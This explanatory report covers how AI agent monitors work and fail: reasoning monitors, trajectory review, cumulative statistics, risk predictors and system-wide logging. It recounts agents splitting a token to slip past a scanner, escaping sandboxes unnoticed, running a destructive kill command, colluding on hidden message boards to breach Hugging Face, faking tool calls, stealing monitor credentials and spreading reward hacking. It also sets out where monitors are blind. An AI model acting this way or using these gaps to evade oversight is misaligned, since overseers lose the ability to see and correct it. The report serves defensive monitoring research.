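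1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this result as an example of why.

The result is awkward for anyone who builds a monitor, because the obvious response to a worrying sentence in a model's reasoning is to train the model not to produce it. *CoT Monitoring* had found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passes a monitor could improve its behaviour when the training pressure was light. Google's run suggests that the same kind of pressure can also make the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

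### Actions remain visible

One reply is that an agent still has to act. Even if it leaves a refund out of its reasoning, it has to call the payment system to make the refund, and the shop can log that call.

Monitors can detect some harms without access to the agents' reasoning. AgenTest's checks used only the agents' messages, tool calls and changes to the database, and they agreed with human reviewers on 97.6% of runs. The violations that left no trace in the final state were still visible in the conversation or the tool calls. So a monitor may hardly need the reasoning if there is a clear written rule and the log covers every way the agent can act.

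The reply is weaker when the agent is trying to avoid notice. AISI told models to try to escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for another recent model, which AISI identifies only by a code name.

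The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The Mythos version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which supports AISI's view that monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. However, AISI sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

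Visible actions help least when an honest agent would take the same ones. Suppose the shop asks its agent to find out why refunds have risen, and the agent reads some records and reports that it found no pattern. It might have looked carefully and found nothing, or it might have stopped as soon as it saw the shared cards. The log would contain the same searches and report in both cases.

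## How does a trajectory monitor work?

A trajectory monitor uses the growing record of an agent's work to determine when to raise an alarm. The three main methods are to have a language model judge the record, to use a statistic that adds up small departures from normal, and to use a predictor that estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
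|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the record | Messages, tool calls, results and, if available, reasoning | A verdict or severity level, with a reason | It misses a link between distant steps, or its verdict swings from step to step |
| A statistic adds up deviations | One number per hour or per step | A running total and an alarm level | It counts the wrong thing, or a busy week sets it off |
| A predictor looks ahead | A few facts about the current situation | The chance of a later violation | The facts leave out something that matters |

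### What the record has to contain

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a framework for overseeing agents that records more than ordinary software logs do. It distinguishes three kinds of event:

- **Cognitive events**, such as setting a goal, starting a plan or reading from memory.
- **Action events**, such as calling a tool or asking for access to a system.
- **Coordination events**, such as messaging another agent, starting a sub-agent or handing a decision to a person.

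Each event also carries the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy that applies. For the shop's sixth refund, the record would include the agent's goal (to answer a particular ticket), the account lookup and the payment. The shop still has to choose which details to store with each event. If it stores neither the card number nor a coded version of it, no monitor can tell that six refunds went to one card.

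How much a company can record depends on its software. Some agent frameworks, such as LangChain, notify an outside program at every stage, so MI9 can collect all three kinds of event. Simpler software around a model exposes mostly actions. In MI9's own test, a rival setup that recorded tool calls but no cognitive events detected 69% of violations, while MI9 detected 99.8%. However, a language model wrote all 1,033 scenarios and their event logs in MI9's format, and another instance of a model judged the results. The test therefore can't show how often real violations would appear in cognitive events. MI9's very low "false positive rate" is also hard to use, because it divides false alarms by all detections instead of by all harmless cases.

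A cognitive event may be only the agent's self-report, and an agent that drifts from its task doesn't necessarily log a new goal.

Events can also arrive late or out of order. MI9 holds events briefly to put them back in order, and Wang and colleagues argue that very late events can cause misses but never false alarms. That seems wrong for one of their own example rules, which requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. If the manager approves the transfer in time but the record of the approval is delayed, the monitor will falsely report that the approval is missing.

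### A model reads the whole transcript

The simplest monitor gives a language model the transcript, the user's instructions and any company policy, and asks whether the agent has gone beyond what the instructions and policy allow. Nobody has to anticipate the pattern of misconduct, which helps in cases like one that OpenAI described in July 2026. A scanner blocked a command from its long-running model because the command contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the text that the scanner checked. Each piece looks like meaningless text, but a reader who has just seen the blocked attempt can work out what the pieces are for.

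A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can still misjudge it. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on detecting planted instructions, cites a benchmark on which even leading models reached an F1 score of only 76.7% when they judged whole trajectories. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful cases caught. A monitor that scored 76.7% on both would miss almost a quarter of the harmful trajectories, and almost a quarter of its alarms would be false.

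Longer sessions hurt some monitors much more than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on artificial sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When nothing in the transcript separated good sessions from bad ones, the monitors did no better than guessing at any length. When the transcript did contain enough information, two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. A company whose agents work for hours therefore has to test its monitor on sessions that long.

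### Splitting the record without losing the thread

A monitor can handle a long record by cutting it into windows and judging each one separately. Suppose the shop's agent makes three tool calls for every refund, to read the ticket, look up the account and make the payment. A window of 12 calls then contains four refunds. In the earlier made-up example, the chance of fraud was 39% after four refunds to the same card and passed 90% only at the sixth. A monitor with a 90% alarm threshold will never raise an alarm, because each of the ten windows stops at 39%.

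The monitor therefore has to retain information from earlier steps. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that does this when assessing the quality of long agent runs. The tool splits the record only at safe points, such as after a tool result or a new user instruction, and never between a tool call and its result. It judges each part with some memory of the earlier ones, then combines the judgements at the end. A live monitor can't wait until the end to judge the run, but it can keep a similar memory. That memory helps only if it includes the facts needed for the judgement, such as "four refunds so far to the card ending 4417".

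Ordinary software can keep some of those facts more reliably than a model can. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models track a changing situation over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they received the full history, but held up when they received a verified summary of the current state. The models were doing a task rather than monitoring one, but a monitor that has to count refunds faces much the same problem. The shop's software could keep a table of refunds per card and show it to the monitor along with the latest steps.

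A more general approach is to reorganise the evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) group related pieces of a record into behaviours, arrange the behaviours in a graph and link each piece to its source. In tests with eight models, monitors given this graph were better in most settings at identifying important decisions and finding the evidence for them than monitors given the original record. In the shop's case, forty payments might be grouped into one behaviour, "refunds to the card ending 4417", with a link to each payment. The links also let the person who receives the alarm check it without searching the transcript.

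### Judging an unfinished trajectory

A live monitor has to judge the trajectory again at each step, and its judgement can change abruptly. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tracks the harm score that a small guard model, AgentDoG-4B, gave one trajectory. The score was 1.00 when the model had only the user's request, 0.00 once the agent began a search, and 1.00 again from the moment the agent retrieved a note.

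A monitor that raised an alarm at any high score would have done so before the agent had acted. The request may well have been dangerous, but a well-trained agent refuses dangerous requests. The paper notes that the same early evidence appears in trajectories that end in a refusal, which are rightly labeled safe in its data. Judging the trajectory only after it ends avoids this kind of false alarm, but the agent may have sent the email by then.

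The paper's own monitor, TACIT, reads a model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of asking a model for a written verdict. When the researchers applied the same method to partly written text, it flagged more harmful outputs at every stage than a guard trained specifically for that purpose. But TACIT still needs a threshold, and if that threshold is single and fixed, its decisions can depend on what the user asked for instead of what the agent did.

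### OpenAI's monitors

The monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 is a large-scale example of model-based review. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it had reviewed tens of millions of the company's internal coding trajectories over five months. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to review the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigned any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level.

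The monitor raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day. That is fewer than 1 in 10,000 trajectories, which is few enough for people to investigate properly. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work, so the low number of alerts doesn't show that the monitor caught most of the misconduct. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported and found others that might have gone unnoticed, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice. It also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several ways.

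Monitoring also missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local setups. Out of tens of millions of trajectories, that could still be tens of thousands, and agents in unusual setups might have unusual access.

One case it found resembled the split token. After an "Access is denied" error, an agent disguised some suspicious content and built it up in small steps so that no single step looked bad. It eventually switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the workaround, and rewriting them made such incidents rarer but didn't end them. IT Brief UK also reports that OpenAI hoped faster reviews would eventually allow checks before an action runs.

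The July version moved some way towards this. It reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds them, it can pause the session and ask the user to look, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This works best when the user understands the task and didn't want the shortcut. It could still help the shop when a fraudster has planted instructions, because the fraudster isn't the user, but a dishonest user could press "continue".

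To test the new system, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It published no figures.

This replay test is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The model didn't always repeat its original misconduct, partly because of randomness and partly because of imperfect reconstructions. A rerun without misconduct could mean that the model behaved better, not that the monitor worked. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test doesn't measure how well they handle new kinds of misconduct.

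The severity ratings are debatable too. In one missed case, the model's commands were all hanging, so it issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. If it had run, the rating might have been higher, although the monitor would have had the same information when the model issued it. In another case, the model started a second coding agent with permission checks switched off, although it didn't need to.

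By October 2026, OpenAI was using several methods in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states), then a model that reviews the record, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Layering lets a company reserve its most expensive methods for the most suspicious cases. But if each layer passes on only what it flags, later layers can't catch anything the first one missed.

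### A statistic adds up small deviations

Some harmful patterns are too faint to notice in any one hour but obvious over a day. Factories have a similar problem when a machine gradually starts to overfill its bottles. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method now called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

Here xₜ is how far hour *t* is above normal, measured in standard deviations (the typical size of random variation). The allowance *k* is subtracted every hour so that small, harmless deviations don't add up. The total can't fall below zero, so a quiet week can't offset later deviations. The alarm level is *h*.

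Suppose the shop normally makes 25 refunds an hour, with a standard deviation of 5. A fraudster spreads the forty refunds over eight hours, which raises the number to 30 an hour, or one standard deviation above normal. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, the total rises by 0.5 an hour:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

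The alarm comes at hour 8. A simple hourly limit of three standard deviations would fire only at 40 refunds in an hour, which never happens.

Real refunds don't arrive so evenly. If the hourly numbers vary normally and independently, the simple limit will fire by chance after about 44 hours of fraud on average. It will also raise a false alarm about once a month. CUSUM with *h* = 4 takes about 8 hours to detect the fraud but raises a false alarm about every two weeks. Raising *h* to 4.8 makes false alarms as rare as with the simple limit, and detection still takes only about 10 hours.

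A patient fraudster could stay below the allowance. Two extra refunds an hour are only 0.4 standard deviations above normal, so on average the total would shrink, and the shop would keep losing $90 an hour. A smaller *k* would make the monitor more sensitive to this, but also to harmless changes.

### Choosing what to count

CUSUM detected the fraud in the example only as the fortieth refund went out, when the shop had lost the full $1,800. If all forty refunds go to one card, it works much better to count only refunds to cards that have already had one that week. Suppose the shop normally makes one of these repeat refunds an hour, with a standard deviation of 1. The fraud adds four repeats in the first hour and five in the second. CUSUM reaches 3.5 after one hour and 8 after two, so the alarm comes after ten refunds and a loss of $450. The simple limit fires even sooner, after the first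 hour, because that hour's jump is large enough to exceed it.

Neither method can tell this fraud from the school's refunds for its tablet covers.

MI9 compares the overall mix of an agent's events with what is normal for its current goal, because an agent that investigates fraud will naturally read more customer records than one that answers tickets. MI9 measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ more. An agent could declare a new goal to get a more lenient baseline, so MI9 accepts a new goal only if the agent's behaviour fits it. When a drift alarm is raised, MI9 scrutinises the agent more closely rather than blocking it automatically.

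The mix of events can stay normal while the harm grows. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* gives an example in which an attacker sends repeated transfers of $4,800 to one destination, each just under a $5,000 approval limit. After four transfers, the measured drift in the agent's tool use is only about 2% of the alarm level, because transfers are part of its job. A separate rule that adds up transfers to the same destination is needed to block the fifth.

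A monitored statistic can improve while performance gets worse. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, none of the automatic measures tested gave early warning of collapsing accuracy that was reliable across models. The coherence of the models' answers hardly changed, and their stability improved as accuracy fell.

### A simulated case of gradual bias

In the case from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* where a monitor intervened at operation 300, an agent screens loan applications, 12% of which come from members of a minority group. At first the agent rejects 12% of applicants from every group. Its rejection rate for the minority then rises steadily towards 38% by the 500th application, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%.

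At application 300, the gap between the groups has reached 15.6 percentage points. This exceeds a target the company set, so the system becomes stricter about disparities and the gap stops growing. An ordinary statistical test would have detected the problem at about application 408, which gives the reported lead of 108 applications.

However, *Governing What You Cannot Observe* applies its equations to assumed numbers in a constructed scenario and reports no measured detection or false-alarm rates. The comparison also favors the earlier alarm, because the company's target applies to the current gap, which the scenario specifies, while the statistical test uses the average gap since the start. At application 408, the current gap is 21.2 points, but the average is only about 10.6. A real monitor would have to estimate the current gap from recent decisions. The latest 100 applications would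 include only about 12 from the minority group, so one more rejection would change that group's rate by about 8 points.

The system also contains a forecast, which didn't help. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of an overall safety index and estimates when the index will reach zero. At application 300, it predicted that this would take another 1,219 applications, so it raised no alarm. The index averages three measures, and the two healthy ones hid the decline in the third. In this case, a plain limit on the third measure worked better than the forecast. The paper suggests forecasting each measure separately, which would have helped.

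### Predicting a later violation

A predictor is meant to raise an alarm before the agent breaks a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that is cooking when its owner asks it to fetch a package. Under the rule, the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. When the robot walks out of the door, it becomes more likely to break the rule, though it hasn't broken it yet.

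ProbGuard makes its prediction in four steps:

1. **Choose the facts.** An expert lists a few yes-or-no facts that matter to the rule, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether ten minutes have passed. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
2. **Count the moves.** The researchers record the agent at work and count how often it goes from one state to another. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that move has a probability of about 17%.
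3. **Calculate the risk.** From these probabilities, a program works out the chance that the agent will reach an unsafe state from each of the others.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** While the agent works, the monitor looks up its current state. If the probability of staying safe is below the threshold θ, it intervenes.

The third step is simpler than it sounds. Suppose that at each step, a robot that is away from a lit stove has a 60% chance of having the stove turned off, a 30% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of passing the time limit. If *p* is the chance that it eventually breaks the rule, then

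p = 0.1 + 0.3p, so p = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 14%.

The probability of staying safe is about 86%. With a threshold of θ = 0.9, the monitor would intervene immediately, even though the agent has not broken the rule and the most likely outcome is harmless.

ProbGuard can respond by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its instructions. The warning states the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, and the agent then reconsiders its plan. The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

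| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but it also prevented five in six of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent at the same threshold was a much better compromise. It was safer than stopping the agent at θ = 0.5 and let it complete more tasks. This suggests that a prediction is often more useful as advice to the agent than as a reason to stop it, at least when the agent isn't trying to cause harm.

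### How much warning is useful?

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios, by up to 38.66 seconds. But the longest warning came at θ = 0.7, and at that setting the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe test drive. At θ = 0.5, it raised one in 75% of them.

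At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms. Its seven warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with a median of 6.22 seconds. Three came less than a second before, too late for a person to react. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate a risk, so the shortest warning would arrive after the violation.

The predictions also depend on how well the chosen facts describe the situation. ProbGuard assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. If the shop's only fact were "the last refund was under $50", the state and the forecast would be the same after the fortieth such refund as after the first. The shop could add facts such as "at least three refunds to this card", but each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Five facts give at most 32 states, and twenty give at most about a million.

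More states require more data. The researchers recorded 30 runs for each task or driving scenario. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true risk. This guarantee would cover only errors from having too little data, not errors from a bad choice of facts.

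Rare harms make this worse. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move nobody has observed doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose the shop observes 30 occasions on which a card has had three refunds, and none of them leads to fraud. If there are two possible next states, the estimated chance of fraud is

(0 + 1) / (30 + 2) ≈ 3%.

Without the added one, it would be zero. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the 3% comes almost entirely from the adjustment.

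### Learning from deliberate mistakes

Another way to get enough failures is to create them. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to follow teams of agents and decide after every step whether to continue or raise an alarm. The model looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have let the team succeed.

The researchers collected about 2,300 trajectories from maths, coding and research tasks. They inserted a mistake at a known step in some successful runs, let the agents continue, and discarded the examples where the agents recovered. In runs that had failed naturally, several language models had to agree on where the decisive error was. The researchers then trained the monitor on pairs of records that differed by a single step. One record stopped just before the error, where the right answer was to continue, and the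 other included the error.

On trajectories not used in training, AgentForesight raised a false alarm in 2.4% of the successful runs and located the exact step of the error in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, located almost as many errors (54.0%) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of the successful runs. The training therefore helped mostly by reducing false alarms. AgentForesight was less accurate on open-ended research tasks than on maths and coding, where errors are easier to locate.

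One of those research tasks shows how hard the timing is. A search agent returned the wrong town at step 3, Horwich instead of Bolton, and the other agents accepted it. AgentForesight identified the search agent as the source of the error but placed the error at step 5. Gemini 3 Flash flagged a harmless plan at step 2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged nothing.

AgentForesight predicts task failure, which isn't the same as harm. It raises an alarm after an error has occurred but, ideally, before the error has ruined the result. A misbehaving agent may complete its task without making such an error, as the shop's agent did when it issued all forty refunds.

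## What must be watched when many agents share a system?

If each of the forty refunds took place in its own session, even a perfect monitor of single trajectories couldn't catch them without also flagging every ordinary refund. Each record would look like an honest customer's refund for a faulty product. The evidence is that the forty sessions share a card, and no single record contains that fact.

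Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack in these terms. A user splits a harmful goal *h* into requests q₁ to qₖ that achieve it together but not individually:

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

Here ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". A monitor can at least find all the requests in one transcript if they go to one agent, but if they go to several, the harm may not be visible in any single transcript.

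Attackers already use this method. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) concludes more generally that a group of agents may lack safety properties that its members have. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers and similarly finds that agents often fail because of how models, memory, tools and other agents interact, and that tests of the separate parts don't cover these interactions.

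### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in about ten weeks after the first message.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI evaluator METR published an investigation carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, and checking OpenAI's report was outside its scope. The account of what happened in May and on 19 July therefore relies on OpenAI's own report.

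On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that other agents also used: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the store gradually became a message board. Anyone who searched the store could have found the note, and the agent's chain of thought mentioned the idea of communicating this way. But one odd file in a package store is weak evidence of a problem. The agent also didn't have to break in to write the note, because agents were allowed to use the store. They shared one login, so it would have been hard to tell from the login alone which agent had written what.

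In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. These were the two most important facts, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. One possible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things, which makes an alarm easy to dismiss.

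On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the Artifactory store. They removed the shared login, blocked the weaknesses they had found and switched to a rebuilt store on 6 July. This dealt with a security problem in one piece of software but did not explain why so many separate agents had been using it in the same way.

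The rebuild also cleared the message board, a side effect according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says responders preserved the old storage, so the rebuild may not have destroyed all the evidence, but it did remove the messages from the system in daily use. METR received only one transcript from before the rebuild and saw no board activity from the ten days before it.

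Clearing the board didn't change what the models had learned. The research model behind most of the break-in had trained while agents had access to the first board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board by writing messages in folder names.

On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents used them to get into Hugging Face's systems. They mostly wanted to learn how to fool the program they thought would score their work. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

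The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." But nobody was reading this reasoning, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on these tests.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software uses language models to separate security signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

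On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The activity came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies found the link by comparing records that neither could have fully interpreted alone.

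OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says only that they "could have". The stronger "should have" seems fair, since staff had recognised the message board at least twice before the outage.

### Would it have been enough to watch each agent?

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation, but it is plausible given how explicit the agents were. The incident was mainly a failure to run monitors and to pass on what people had seen.

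Some sessions would still have been hard to interpret on their own. On 11 July, one agent listed and read four files that other agents had put in a public Hugging Face dataset. The files contained data from compromised servers, but the agent never accessed those servers directly. Its tool calls alone would have looked much like an ordinary download.

Separate alarms also wouldn't have shown how large the problem was. Seven hundred reports of an agent misusing a login could mean seven hundred unrelated failures or one organised attack. The responses should differ, because stopping one agent in an organised attack does little if the others can still use what it discovered.

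### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents influence one another in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. Agents could respond honestly, by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

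Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared file was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the file was empty and the instructions lacked that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

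The effect varied between models. With GPT-4.1, 86% of agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, compared with 9% otherwise. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. This comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied their neighbours, because cheating became more common each round, so agents in later rounds were more likely both to cheat and to have a cheating neighbour. The experiments that changed only what an agent could read are stronger evidence of copying.

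A monitor that watches one agent at a time could have caught many of these cheats, since they were visible in the code. In six of the experiments, Vaid's revised detector was right in at least 99.4% of the cases it flagged. But a single-agent monitor would have reported each cheat as a separate violation, without showing that they were connected. Searching for copied text might not have revealed the connection either, because every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote original code.

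Tests on isolated agents would also have underestimated how many agents cheat in a network. In teams of 256 that had no earlier work to read, 2 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, two or three of the 191 non-planted agents in a network would cheat. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, the rate reached 30%, or about 57 agents.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 34% of the next agents cheated after reading it. A company may therefore need to remove the rejected code as well as block the agent that produced it, though Vaid hasn't tested whether removal works. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%.

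These results come from programming problems with one deliberately faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The networks also worked on a second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated. So the study shows that cheating can spread very quickly, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### What system-level monitoring needs

System-level monitoring has to connect evidence that normally sits in different places. The Hugging Face incident and Vaid's experiments suggest five requirements.

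**Identities that last.** Each agent needs a system-assigned identity that stays attached to its actions after a session ends. Agents shared a login on OpenAI's first message board and could post on the July board without logging in. They named themselves, often after their tasks. To match messages to agents, METR had to search about 1,300 transcripts for the actions that had produced the messages. It also had to reconstruct when each action took place, because the transcripts didn't record the times. Individual logins and timestamps would have made much of this a simple lookup.

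The people and accounts that an agent deals with also need lasting identities. For the shop, this means a coded card number that stays the same across sessions.

**Links between agents.** When one agent gives work to another, the record should show who assigned it and under whose authority. A platform can easily log the helpers that an agent starts through an official tool, but informal delegation, which was common on the message board, is harder to log. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

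The same links show where a permission came from. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. A monitor that traced the permission to its source would have found that no person had given it. FORGE can trace influence from one agent to another, but only through channels it records.

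Monitoring must cover the logs of shared resources, because any place where one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel, even if nobody designed it as one. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that in a 100-agent Google DeepMind experiment, fraudulent proofs spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

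The log should record what each agent reads as well as what it writes. In Vaid's experiments, the agents at risk were the ones that had seen a cheat, and a log of writes alone wouldn't identify them.

The log must also be independent of the agents. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) points out that an agent writes part of its own trajectory, and that some evidence of harm exists only in the state of the system around the agent. In the OpenAI incident, agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The fakes METR found were small experiments, but they show why a company shouldn't rely on transcripts alone. The log also needs protection. On 19 July, agents obtained login details for the security tool that OpenAI was using to watch its systems.

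Some patterns appear only when software counts small events across many sessions. Within three hours of the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents normally used Artifactory to fetch packages, so a count of distinct agents creating folders there would have risen sharply that evening.

Message counts can also help show why agents are posting. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the tasks were impossible, and a table of messages by task would have suggested that agents were turning to the board because they were stuck.

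**Someone needs the authority to combine the evidence.** At OpenAI, one team saw the board in May, on-call staff learned of it in June, and others investigated the crash in July. Better logs might not have helped if each group had still judged only its own part. Whoever has this authority must be able to get records from every team, ask another company for help, and stop a run while the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

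That person will also need software to read the evidence, and the software can be wrong. METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and METR didn't notice for some time. METR also couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family, which should make them less likely to share the faults of the agents they watch.

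### More records, more coincidences

Collecting more records also produces more connections that mean nothing. Two unrelated customers will almost never have the same card number, but a fraudster can use several cards. The shop then has to compare weaker clues, such as postcodes. Suppose there are 100,000 equally common postcodes. The expected number of pairs of unrelated refunds that share one is

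n(n − 1) / 2 × 1/100,000.

The shop would find about 5 such pairs with 1,000 refunds a month and about 500 with 10,000, because the number of coincidences grows with the square of the number of records. Each additional kind of clue adds more coincidences. Matches are also more common in practice because real postcodes vary in size.

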